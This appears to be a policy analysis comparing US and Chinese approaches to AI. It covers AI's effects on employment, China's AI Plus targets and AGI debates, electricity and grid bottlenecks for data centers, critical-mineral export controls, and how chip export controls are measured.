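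The Council's main reason for optimism is Jevons' paradox, in which people sometimes use more of a resource after learning to use it more efficiently. In the 1860s William Stanley Jevons noticed that better engines had increased the demand for coal. For AI to raise employment in the same way, it has to make workers more productive, firms have to pass the savings on as lower prices, and customers have to buy much more in response. If AI halves the labor needed for each tax return, accountants keep their jobs only if clients buy twice as many returns, and most people need just one a year. Demand for software, however, could plausibly more than double. The Council cites radiologists, whose employment is historically high despite predictions that AI would replace them.

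The Council says AI could break the historical pattern if it came to work as independently as people do, or if it greatly raised productivity without creating new demand for labor. The first condition is close to a definition of AGI, which the report leaves out.

### Whether it is reasonable to wait

The administration's statements are good evidence that it is neglecting the larger economic change. The president expects AI to eclipse the Industrial Revolution but has offered only $50 million to retrain the people it displaces. His economists compared AI with the event that divided rich countries from poor ones, but did not analyze the kind of AI most likely to cause another such divide. Carollo and colleagues, another group of government economists, also treat AI's future effects on work and productivity as beyond their scope. Neither group's 2026 work analyzed the outcomes for which the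 government would need the most time to prepare.

The economic data give officials better grounds for patience. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working people and equipment harder. This measure grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose by about 2.5 percent. Carollo and colleagues think the recent rise in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman sees small signs of a gain from AI but calls them debatable.

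Acting early could also mean choosing the wrong policy. Retraining helps if displaced workers can move into other jobs, but not if AI can soon do those jobs too. A tax on automation could slow AI adoption just when American firms needed to reorganize faster than Chinese ones. Large new payments to households would be badly timed. Furman says that the Fed already considers the economy to be at full employment and that inflation is above its target. More demand would push interest rates up further.

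These are good reasons not to spend heavily yet, but they don't explain the lack of preparation. Congress could pass income support now that would begin only if employment in exposed occupations fell by a set amount, which would cost almost nothing if the fall never came. Unemployment insurance already works somewhat like this, but it mostly excludes people who have never held a job, and the early evidence of harm is among people starting their careers. The Treasury could estimate how much revenue it would lose if wages shrank as a share of income. The Council could model AGI without predicting when it will arrive, just as defense planners study wars they don't expect to fight.

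## How Beijing plans for AI in its economy

Beijing's plan for AI concentrates on getting the whole economy to use it, and sets dates by which most of the country should be doing so. Washington's plan focuses on leading the AI industry. In its stated plans, China therefore comes closer than the United States to treating AI-driven economic change as a strategic priority. But the percentages Beijing has published don't reliably show how much the economy will change, and Beijing depends on local governments, banks and companies for most of the results.

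### What the targets count

The main policy is "AI Plus", which China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued in August 2025. It covers science, industry, consumption, public well-being, government and international cooperation. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, coordinates it. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

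China's 90 percent target for 2030 concerns smart devices and agents. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, misreads it as a goal of integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. The State Council's examples of smart devices include phones, computers, cars and wearables with AI built in, but the State Council does not define the rate. If people replaced their phones every three years and every new phone had AI, two thirds of them would own an AI phone within two years, even if nobody worked differently.

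The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, covers the years to 2030. EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, includes one chapter on computing power, algorithms and data and another on spreading AI through the economy. VandeHei counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, about five times as many as in the previous one. The table combines the AI Plus target with the plan's most relevant targets.

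| Target | Recent figure | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration of smart devices and AI agents | none given | over 70% by 2027, over 90% by 2030 |
| Core digital industries' share of GDP | 10.5% (2024) | 12.5% by 2030 |
| Growth in research and development spending | 9.1% (2025) | over 7% a year |
| Growth in output per worker | 6.1% (2025) | faster than GDP |
| Urban unemployment | about 5% (2026) | below 5.5% |

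The Five-Year Plan labels its four targets in this table "anticipatory", meaning the government expects to reach them but does not hold officials strictly to them. Its binding targets cover schooling, the environment, and grain and energy capacity.

To reach 12.5 percent of GDP in six years, the core digital industries must grow about 3 percentage points a year faster than the whole economy. These industries make digital products and services, such as chips and software. If a steel mill used AI to make more steel with the same staff, GDP would rise but digital output would not, so the digital share would fall slightly. The target therefore measures little of the wide use of AI that AI Plus is meant to bring about.

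Some of these targets would probably exist without AI. China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* shows that the previous plan also had a target for the digital share (10 percent) and the same 7 percent target for research spending.

*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan's April 2026 testimony to a US House committee, describes China's new $138 billion national venture capital fund. One of the fund's main targets is embodied AI, meaning AI that controls robots and other machines, but it also supports other technologies, so it is hard to tell how much of the money is for AI.

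Beijing's clearest sacrifice is in chips, where it is accepting slower progress in AI now for independence later. Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, yet the government limits their use of foreign chips so that Huawei and other domestic suppliers can win customers and catch up. According to *China's next five-year bet*, by the German China-research institute MERICS, self-reliance remained Beijing's top goal even after Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers. AI has expanded this policy but did not create it, since China's chip program is decades old.

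### From a national target to a factory

Manufacturing shows how a national aim reaches individual firms. The State Council asked for AI at every stage of industry, from design to production. Ministries then wrote a more detailed plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). It includes numerical targets, such as choosing 1,000 benchmark enterprises and developing two or three globally influential companies that dominate their field. The State Council tells provincial-level governments to adapt AI Plus to local conditions.

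Suppose one province chooses a maker of machine parts. The Five-Year Plan calls for more long-term lending to manufacturers that upgrade, so a state bank lends the firm 50 million yuan over five years for robots and inspection software. At full production the equipment saves 12 million yuan a year, enough to repay the principal in just over four years. If weak orders keep the factory at 60 percent of capacity and the savings shrink in proportion, repayment takes almost seven years. The bank then has to extend the loan or record a loss.

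Weak demand may be the most serious obstacle. The Five-Year Plan describes demand as sluggish and its mismatch with strong supply as acute. If every parts maker borrows to raise output, prices fall and customers get most of the savings. The province could rescue its chosen firm with a subsidy, but the Plan also lists local government debt and smaller financial institutions among the country's main risks. A heavily indebted province might have to borrow more to save an overexpanded factory.

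Provinces may also duplicate one another's spending. Chan notes that local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to collect training data. One good laboratory could supply robot makers across the country, but each province has a reason to want its own, for the jobs and tax revenue. Some rivalry is useful because provinces can try different methods and copy whatever works. Beijing evidently thinks there is too much of it, since the Plan calls for an end to local protectionism, rules on how local governments attract investors, and closer supervision of public projects to avoid wasteful construction.

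Officials could also reach the target without changing much. A ministry can count benchmark enterprises more easily than it can measure their productivity, and a factory with one AI camera may count as a user just as a factory redesigned around AI does. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that over 30 percent of larger manufacturers had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *Workers in China worry over being replaced as they adapt* (Chan and Fu, 2026) cites a market research estimate of 47.5 percent of industrial firms, up from 9.6 percent a year earlier. Such a jump is more likely to come from trials and chatbots than from thousands of rebuilt production lines.

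The State Council asks for "fault tolerance" in trials of new applications. This could encourage managers to try more ambitious uses of AI, though it may also make it harder to punish them for wasteful projects.

### The problems AI is meant to solve

China's leaders have reasons to want automation whatever they believe about AGI. They aim to double GDP per head between 2020 and 2035, which requires average growth of about 4.7 percent a year. The Five-Year Plan gives only a "reasonable range" for growth, without a figure.

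China is also running short of workers. According to VandeHei, its population has shrunk for four years in a row, and the number of people over 60 is almost as large as the whole US population. In 2025 output per worker grew by 6.1 percent and GDP by 5 percent, which implies that the number of workers fell by about 1 percent. If the workforce kept shrinking at that rate, output per worker would have to grow by about 6 percent a year to keep GDP growing at 5 percent. Chan and Fu report a projection that by 2050 China will have fewer than two working-age people for each retiree.

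Limited access to chips makes robots and cheap, efficient models more attractive. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Chan. Chinese companies can't easily outspend American ones on giant data centers, but they have strong suppliers of the motors, batteries and sensors that robots need.

Unemployment gives Beijing a reason for caution about AI, with the youth rate at about 19 percent in August 2026. An aging population doesn't solve this, because AI threatens many of the office jobs that graduates want, while many of the jobs that are hard to fill are in factories or elder care. AI Plus therefore directs AI agents toward work that is dangerous or short of staff.

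Chan and Fu report that consumer spending has lagged partly because people worry about losing their jobs. AI Plus includes measures to sell new devices and services to consumers, but AI mainly helps firms produce more. Unless households also earn and spend more, China's factories could become more efficient and still have too few buyers.

### Whether China's leaders seek AGI

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is a general-purpose technology that would strengthen many industries and services, not AGI. As evidence, he cited national programs since 2017, which aim to put AI into manufacturing, health care, research and government. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, but thinks policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficiency, adoption and physical machines. AEI's *China's AI Strategy* similarly found that most delegates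 at one of China's annual parliamentary meetings considered AGI a distant goal, although some had called for a moonshot the year before.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. It argues that the leadership treats frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption as reinforcing each other, and notes that the Beijing city government and other local governments have had AGI initiatives since 2020. It also links the AI Plus targets to AGI, but that link is weak because a country could reach 90 percent penetration of smart devices and ordinary agents without coming near AGI.

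The Five-Year Plan gives the Jamestown Foundation's view a little more support. It calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", using a Chinese term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. Zilan Qian reads it as AGI in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* because the same passage mentions general-purpose models separately. But the phrase takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document, as a commenter notes in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*. The Plan's goals for brain science also include a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but it sets no date or budget for either aim.

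Chinese laboratories show much more interest in AGI. According to Qian, the head of Z.ai, a leading AI company, wants to build a system that acts in the world and improves itself by observing the results. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects AI to surpass its training this way. Many Chinese researchers think AGI will need a body, or at least experience of the physical world, whereas American companies focus more on AI that writes code and does AI research. China's shortage of chips makes the physical approach more appealing, though Qian thinks many researchers sincerely believe in it.

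State money already supports some of this work. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its AI system had discovered over 100 new neural network designs in two days. The system also records its tool use and feeds the records back into training. Qian considers this an attempt at recursive self-improvement, but the institute described it in the terms of AI Plus. Officials could therefore be funding AGI research that they think of as research into useful agents.

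The Wire China argues that two strong new models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, surprised only those who wrongly took Beijing's interest in AI adoption to mean that it had no interest in frontier models. The models are good evidence of what Chinese companies can do and want to do, but weaker evidence of what the leadership wants, because a company that sells AI has commercial reasons to build the best model it can.

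President Xi Jinping has described AI in grander terms than the plans use. Tom's Hardware's *Xi Jinping calls AI 'epoch-making' as China's focus tightens on domestic tech* (2026) reports that in January 2026 he called it an "epoch-making" transformation, though he mentioned quantum computing and biotechnology alongside it. At the World AI Conference in July, he asked how people should get along with thinking machines and warned about loss of control. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, considers this his first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. But she finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders share Western researchers' concern that AI might pursue its own goals. In Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

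Public documents are better evidence of what leaders want officials and companies to do than of what those leaders believe. Vague wording lets different groups read their own aims into a policy. For example, Qian describes state-backed laboratories that use AI Plus to justify research they hope will lead to AGI. Counting mentions of AGI is also unreliable, because a laboratory may automate AI research without using the term.

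The most revealing discussions take place in private, and outsiders see only summaries of them. Qian reports that Zheng Nanning, a scientist and professor, briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership group, at a session Xi chaired in April 2025. Zheng takes AGI seriously and thinks it has to cope with physical surroundings and people, not only with data. Paul Triolo explains in an earlier DigiChina forum that Xi uses study sessions to learn from experts and to signal his views to an industry. The published summaries therefore serve a purpose too.

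How the government uses chips and money would be better evidence of its plans than its speeches. If Beijing were racing to AGI, it would probably concentrate the country's best chips in a few projects and restrict the release of leading models. But the Five-Year Plan promises only feasibility studies for building the largest AI computing clusters, and Xi reaffirmed his support for open-source AI in July. China does have a crash program to make chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, but those chips could serve either ordinary industry or a later push for AGI.

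Chan's account therefore fits current policy best. Qian mostly agrees, calling Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", but warns that AGI's advocates are gaining influence. If China's top leaders changed their minds, they could redirect the laboratories and chip factories that the country is already building.

### Workers who lose their jobs

Some Chinese workers have already lost their jobs to AI. Chan and Fu interviewed Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid off Fei and about 160 colleagues. Chinese media reported that the number of live-action short dramas made for phones fell by about 75 percent in a year as producers turned to AI.

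The Chinese government's actions in 2026 suggest that it worries about white-collar job losses, although VandeHei writes that China doesn't worry much about them. In January the labor ministry promised a policy on AI and employment, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*. The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* reports that the State Council's employment plan for 2026 to 2030, issued in June, ordered officials to track how AI creates and destroys jobs. Huang notes in *China unveils employment-first plan, includes developing new AI-related jobs* that graduates and migrant workers were already under growing pressure. On October 23 the State Council's General Office published guidelines with 18 tasks, from AI training to stronger social security for people without regular jobs.

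The guidelines intervene more in companies' decisions than anything Washington has done for workers. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) describes instructions to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to manage how fast and how widely labor-intensive industries adopt it. If local officials carry this out, China will give up some productivity to protect jobs, which would indicate that protecting them is a strategic priority.

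Other parts of the guidelines are weaker. They encourage companies to warn employees before introducing AI on a large scale but do not appear to require them to. They call for full and prompt unemployment benefits for eligible workers. As in the United States, these would do little for graduates who have never had a job. Xinhua's summary mentions no budget.

Cai Fang, a prominent Chinese labor economist, wants institutions and policies in place before AI's main impact arrives. Wang Song, who teaches economics at the Communist Party's Central Party School, compares the present risk to the "Engels' pause", the decades of early industrialization when British output grew but wages barely rose. He blames such periods on how societies organize production rather than on the technology, and he wants workers to share the gains.

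The party regards employment as essential to social stability, and ChinaTalk's *China on AI Job Loss* predicted that officials would make AI's effect on jobs a priority for this reason. But under the guidelines, local governments have to both spread AI through industry and keep people employed, and these aims can conflict. A provincial leader can report new AI projects to Beijing long before anyone knows how many jobs they will eliminate.

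## Electricity, land and minerals

Both governments' plans for AI rely on physical supplies that take years to expand. AI models run on chips in data centers, which need a connection to a grid with enough power stations. Chips, transformers and motors also need refined minerals, many of which come mainly from China. A shortage of any of these supplies delays everything that depends on it.

### The slowest links

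Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts six bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years. Two of them, memory and the advanced packaging that joins chips together, are in chipmaking. The other four are gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines. The memory shortage will probably last until at least the end of 2027, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

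Transmission lines can take longer to build than power stations because they cross many people's land and need permits along the route. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, points out that a country can have plenty of electricity while one district can't get any more. In West London, where data centers cluster along a motorway, some housing developers learned from 2022 onward that they might have to wait until 2037 for a grid connection.

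American developers are trying to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas plants beside their data centers. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts (GW) of such projects, but satellite images show land clearing or construction at only about a fifth of them. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas to power data centers worldwide by 2030. A plant without grid backup needs spare generators, so a one-gigawatt data center would need 1.3 to 1.7 GW of generating capacity. Turbine orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, so developers who avoid the wait for the grid may have to wait for turbines instead.

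### What one gigawatt requires

A one-gigawatt data center running at full load all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity (1 GW × 8,760 hours). The table compares this with the two countries' electricity generation.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generation in 2025 | 4,425 TWh | 10,575 TWh |
| Share that one such data center would use | 0.20% | 0.08% |
| Increase in generation during 2025 | 116 TWh | 488 TWh |
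| Data centers that the increase could run | 13 | 56 |

The American figures come from the Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), a monthly federal forecast. China's total comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The increase comes from a report by the China Electricity Council, an industry association, machine-translated in Zhitongcaijing's *China Telecommunication Union* (2026).

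The increase shows how quickly each system can grow. It isn't spare electricity, since power stations produce what customers ask for and other customers took most of it. The EIA expects American generation to rise by another 114 TWh in 2026 but only 56 TWh in 2027, partly because it forecasts a milder summer. The 2027 increase would be enough for six such data centers. Real data centers use less than the maximum, especially in their first years, while operators are still installing servers.

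National electricity totals are not the main problem. The IEA expects data centers worldwide to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025, an increase smaller than the growth in China's generation in 2025 alone. The strain is greater in the United States. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* projected in 2025 that data centers' annual electricity use would grow by about 240 TWh in the United States and about 175 TWh in China between 2024 and 2030. Spread evenly, that would be 40 TWh a year in the United States, about a third of the country's 2025 increase in generation, and 29 TWh a year in China, or 6 percent of its increase.

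### Faster permits and federal land

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 in July 2025 to speed up construction of large data centers and the power equipment they need. The order tells agencies to put qualifying projects through FAST-41, a program that Congress created in 2015. Under FAST-41, federal agencies publish a joint timetable for a project's permits, so anyone can see which agency is late. The program doesn't waive any permits, and it has no authority over local zoning or the queue for a grid connection. According to the Wilson Center, the first data center project to enter the program was an expansion by the company QTS in Richmond, followed by the PORTS Technology Campus in Ohio.

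The order also opens federal land to data centers. The Department of Energy had already listed 16 possible sites in April 2025 and later chose four for a first round. At Savannah River, a nuclear site in South Carolina, the government picked the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a data center that would generate its own electricity. Amentum still needs a final lease, permits, and safety and security reviews.

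The federal government clearly offered the land because of AI. President Joe Biden had ordered a similar program in January 2025, and neither president would have had much reason to put computers on nuclear sites without AI. But developers may need other things more than land. Kauf found that 19 of the 21 large AI data centers under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people, so developers are evidently finding sites near cities without much federal help.

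Fossil-fuel politics explains other parts of the policy better. Executive Order 14318 names gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal among the energy sources it supports, but not wind or solar. The tax law that Trump signed the same month ended wind and solar tax credits early. Yet the EIA expects renewables to meet most of the growth in generation, with 72 GW of new solar capacity and 20 GW of wind in 2026 and 2027, while coal's share falls. If the government had wanted electricity for AI above all, it would have kept supporting the sources that companies were building fastest. Data centers do need power at night and in calm weather. That need justifies adding gas and nuclear plants, but it is a poor reason to discourage solar.

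### Connecting data centers to the grid

The Department of Energy is offering $1.9 billion for grid upgrades through a program called SPARK. Much of the money is for reconductoring, or replacing the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more power. This avoids the slowest part of building a line, which is getting permission for a new route. The program will add no capacity until utilities apply, win grants and do the work. Congress also funded grid upgrades in 2021, before the boom in generative AI, so some program of this kind would probably exist without the boom.

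The order to grid operators could matter more. Six regional operators under federal jurisdiction run the transmission system in much of the country, and on June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told each of them to justify its rules for connecting large customers or change them. The American Public Power Association lists the subjects they had to cover:

- faster studies of requests for service, including alternatives to new lines;
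- clear transmission costs that do not shift onto other customers;
- data centers that share a site with a power station;
- new kinds of service for customers who can cut their use when the grid is short;
- studies of power stations that would serve large customers nearby.

The operators also had 30 days to explain how they would secure enough generation.

The law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored "Show Cause" Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* (2026) explains that FERC did not change any rules itself. Sorg and Paullin (2026), in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*, report that the agency stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted. But commissioner David LaCerte said FERC will dictate the solutions if the operators' answers are inadequate (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

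The original 60-day deadline ended in mid-August. All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19, according to Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*. FERC had meanwhile rejected most of an earlier plan from PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM wanted to cut power at times to large customers that had not brought generation to match their demand. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that the commission found this intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory.

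PJM's new proposal would study connection requests from large customers and power stations in a single one-year review. A joint study makes technical sense because a power station beside a data center may remove the need for a new line. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that the combined review would slow both kinds of connection. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, whose members want to connect quickly.

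None of this had produced much electricity by late August 2026. The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the AI Action Plan and found that the government had completed an administrative output for seven, partly carried out 54 and begun work on nine. It could not verify progress on the other 33. It found no finished data centers, delivered megawatts or shorter waits that it could credit to the plan. A year is a short time for building power lines, so these findings don't show that the policy has failed. So far, the American response consists mostly of permissions, offers and proceedings, while private companies do the building.

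### Who pays for the new equipment

American households paid an average of 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2024, and the EIA expects them to pay 18.2 cents in 2026, 10 percent more. Many voters blame data centers. Utilities also cite fuel prices and the cost of protecting power lines against extreme weather, according to a Facilities Dive (2026) report on an EIA forecast.

A data center can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills, depending on how much electricity it uses. A hypothetical utility with fixed costs of $2 billion a year and sales of 40 TWh has a fixed cost of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. It spends another $400 million a year on equipment for a one-gigawatt data center. If the center runs at full load all year, total sales reach 48.76 TWh and the fixed cost falls to 4.9 cents. If it uses half as much electricity, the fixed cost rises to 5.4 cents. If the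 developer cancels after the utility has built the equipment, the remaining customers pay 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in fixed costs.

Much of the dispute is therefore about who should bear the risk that a data center opens late or not at all. Developers often apply for larger connections than they first need. According to Utility Dive (2026), the EIA cut its forecast of 2026 electricity demand growth by more than a percentage point because less demand from large users had come online than expected, particularly in Texas, though it has since raised the forecast again. A utility can protect households by making developers pay for equipment in advance or commit to a minimum payment, but small AI companies would find that harder than Microsoft would.

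The best-known study of the question is a 2024 report for the legislature of Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers. It found that data centers were paying the full cost of their service, so households were not subsidizing them. But it also estimated that the wider investment needed to meet future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's costs by 2040, as Marciniak recounts. Both findings can be true because new power stations may cost more than old ones, and all customers share the higher average cost.

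State politicians have begun to respond. On August 3, 2026, Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, announced a pause on new data center development, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *AI demand expected to drive U.S. power use to record highs* (2026). Texas has been one of the main places for new data centers. The federal government may be willing to accept higher electricity bills for AI, but it can't make that choice alone because states control most local siting and retail electricity prices.

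### How China builds ahead of demand

China's government aims to expand the electricity supply before industry runs short. Central planners set targets, and state-owned companies own the grid and many of the largest power stations. These companies can accept low returns for a long time. The three grid companies earned 155 billion yuan on revenue of 4.95 trillion yuan in 2025, a margin of about 3 percent.

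That year China added 550 GW of generating capacity, 440 GW of it wind and solar, and spent 639.5 billion yuan (about $90 billion) on its grid. The grid spending is nearly 50 times what SPARK offers, but American utilities pay for most of their grid from customers' bills, so this is a poor measure of how total investment compares. Ding, Sun and Yang (2026) reported in *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%*, written for China's state broadcaster, that the country added more than 47,500 kilometers of high-voltage lines that year. Five provinces, including Inner Mongolia and Sichuan, each sent more than 100 TWh net to other provinces. Since 2022 Beijing has also encouraged companies to build data centers in the west, near cheap electricity, and transmit data instead of power.

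The 550 GW figure makes China's lead look larger than it is. In 2025, China's solar panels generated only about 13 percent of what they would have produced running constantly at full power. A one-gigawatt data center would need almost 8 GW of them, plus batteries or another source for the night. The China Electricity Council expects more than 400 GW of new capacity in 2026, but the grid can count on only about 100 GW of it at peak times (Liao 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*). That 100 GW roughly equals the expected growth in peak demand. Some provinces in the southwest, center and east still expect tight supplies in summer and depend on their neighbors for power.

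Building early is also expensive if the equipment sits idle. In 2025 China added about 91 GW of thermal plants, mostly coal, while output from thermal plants fell by 0.7 percent. Its long-distance direct-current lines carried only about half the electricity they could have. Some of this spare capacity is a reserve for heat waves and droughts, and some would be useful if demand from AI jumped, but a private investor would be reluctant to pay for it just because demand might jump.

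AI explains little of China's power-station construction. China spent 4.7 trillion yuan on power stations between 2021 and 2025, 164 percent more than in the previous five years, and the increase began before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Industry and construction used 64 percent of the country's electricity in 2025. Electricity use by software and IT services grew by 17 percent, according to CGTN (2026), but from a small base. Economic growth, air pollution and dependence on imported fuel gave Beijing enough reason to build, and officials now cite AI as well. In Webull (2026), Zhang Lin of the China Electricity Council says that computing power ultimately depends on electricity and that coordinating the two would give China a competitive advantage. He may be right, but China is short of advanced chips. Electricity can't replace them, though cheap power makes less efficient chips more affordable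 to run.

### Why refining matters more than ore

The United States depends on China for several important minerals. Gallium goes into radar, fast chips and the power electronics that data centers use to convert electricity efficiently. Germanium goes into optical fiber and infrared sensors. Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, make the strong magnets in motors, disk drives and missiles. The International Energy Agency (IEA) warns that some equipment in advanced data centers depends on a few producers, notably China.

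None of these metals is especially scarce in the ground. Gallium occurs in bauxite, the ore of aluminum, at around 50 grams a tonne. The world mines roughly 450 million tonnes of bauxite a year, containing some 22,500 tonnes of gallium, but producers extract less than 1,000 tonnes. They recover it as a by-product at refineries that turn bauxite into alumina, and nearly all the refineries equipped to do this are in China. Australia mines plenty of bauxite but could not quickly replace that capacity.

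Rare earths are hard to refine because they occur together and behave almost identically in chemical reactions. A plant has to separate them through hundreds of repeated steps, using acids and solvents that leave toxic waste. China mines well over half of the world's supply but refines about 90 percent of it. For years the Mountain Pass mine in California shipped its rare-earth concentrate to China for processing, so the United States depended on China even for rare earths mined on its own soil.

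### China's export controls

China controls these exports through licenses. An exporter tells the Ministry of Commerce who will use the material and for what, and the ministry can approve, refuse or delay the sale. In spring 2025, delays alone forced some foreign carmakers to stop production. Licensing also gives Beijing a record of which foreign companies need which materials. Farrell and Newman say a state gains similar information by controlling a network's hub.

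| Rule | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses for gallium and germanium | July 2023 | no end date |
| Ban on sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | December 2024 | suspended until November 27, 2026 |
| Licenses for seven rare earths and their magnets | April 2025 | no end date |
| Licenses for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese material | October 2025 | suspended until November 10, 2026 |

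Beijing agreed to the suspensions after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025. Both suspensions were due to end in November 2026, so the ban and the October rules apply again unless Beijing has extended them. The suspensions never covered the two older licensing systems or a separate ban on selling such materials to the US military.

AI played an indirect part in the first of these rules. China announced the gallium and germanium licenses nine months after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and most observers saw them as retaliation. China imposed the April 2025 controls in response to Trump's tariffs. It had already used this form of pressure in a dispute unrelated to AI, when it held back rare earths from Japan in 2010 during a conflict over islands.

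### Stockpiles, shares and guaranteed prices

The US government has responded by buying reserves, taking shares in companies and guaranteeing prices. The United States has kept a defense stockpile since 1939, and the July 2025 tax law gave it another $2 billion. In February 2026 Trump announced Project Vault, a reserve of about $12 billion for civilian manufacturers, financed mostly by a government loan. Reserves work best for metals that industry uses in tiny amounts. American companies use about 20 tonnes of gallium metal a year, so a year's supply would cost only $20 million even at $1,000 a kilogram. But the country will need a refinery once a stockpile runs out.

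Private investors hesitate to build refineries because Chinese competitors can lower prices until a new plant fails. The previous owner of the Mountain Pass mine went bankrupt in 2015 after prices collapsed. In July 2025 the Pentagon therefore agreed to buy $400 million of stock in the current owner, MP Materials, which made the Pentagon the company's largest shareholder. It also gave the company a ten-year guarantee of $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth material in magnets. If the market price is $60, the government pays the other $50, or $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes.

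The guarantee costs nothing when prices are high, and it removes much of a rival's incentive to drive them down. But it also gives the company less reason to cut costs, and officials could give a favored firm support for a decade while a better one gets none. Shares let taxpayers gain if the company succeeds, but they give the government a financial interest in protecting it from competitors.

These measures would probably exist without AI. The Pentagon made the MP Materials deal, the magnets go into aircraft and cars as well as disk drives, and Trump signed an order on critical minerals in 2017. AI has made gallium more valuable and helped bring new partners into Pax Silica, but concerns about military supply and manufacturing explain most of the policy.

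### Greenland as a test case

American interest in acquiring Greenland, which has large rare-earth deposits, predates the AI boom. President Harry Truman's government offered Denmark $100 million in gold for the island in 1946. Trump first proposed buying it in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, and has wanted it throughout the boom. The United States has had forces there since the Second World War and uses its base at Pituffik to watch for missiles crossing the Arctic.

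Trump has also cited defense, saying in December 2025 that the United States needed Greenland for national security and not for minerals. The next month he threatened tariffs on European allies that opposed him, then withdrew the threat after discussing Arctic security with the head of NATO. He was evidently willing to risk a lot for Greenland, but that alone is not evidence of a connection to AI.

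Minerals play some part in American policy toward Greenland. In June 2025 the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, expressed interest in lending up to $120 million to the Tanbreez rare-earth project in the south of the island. That is a small sum compared with Project Vault, and a letter of interest doesn't commit the bank to lend. A mine would also need a port, power and workers, all of which are scarce there, and its ore would still have to go to a refinery elsewhere. If AI's need for minerals were driving the policy, Washington could get more for its money by adding gallium equipment to an existing alumina refinery in Australia. It agreed to help do that in October 2025 and did not ask for any territory.

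## Controls on chips and remote computing

The United States can restrict exports of chips, much as China can restrict exports of the refined minerals that go into them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run leading AI models, so Washington can limit another country's computing power by deciding where Nvidia may sell. These export controls are some of the better evidence that the US government treats AI as a strategic priority, because American companies lose sales in a large market as a result. But the controls have varied greatly in strictness since 2022, and Chinese companies have found ways to use chips they are not allowed to buy.

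### How a chip control works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. An exporter starts by working out whether a chip is powerful enough for them to apply. Since October 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits

Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, well above the main US export-control limit of 4,800. The formula multiplies by bits because a chip can usually do twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also looks at TPP per square millimeter of chip, so that a buyer can't get around the limit by wiring together many small chips.

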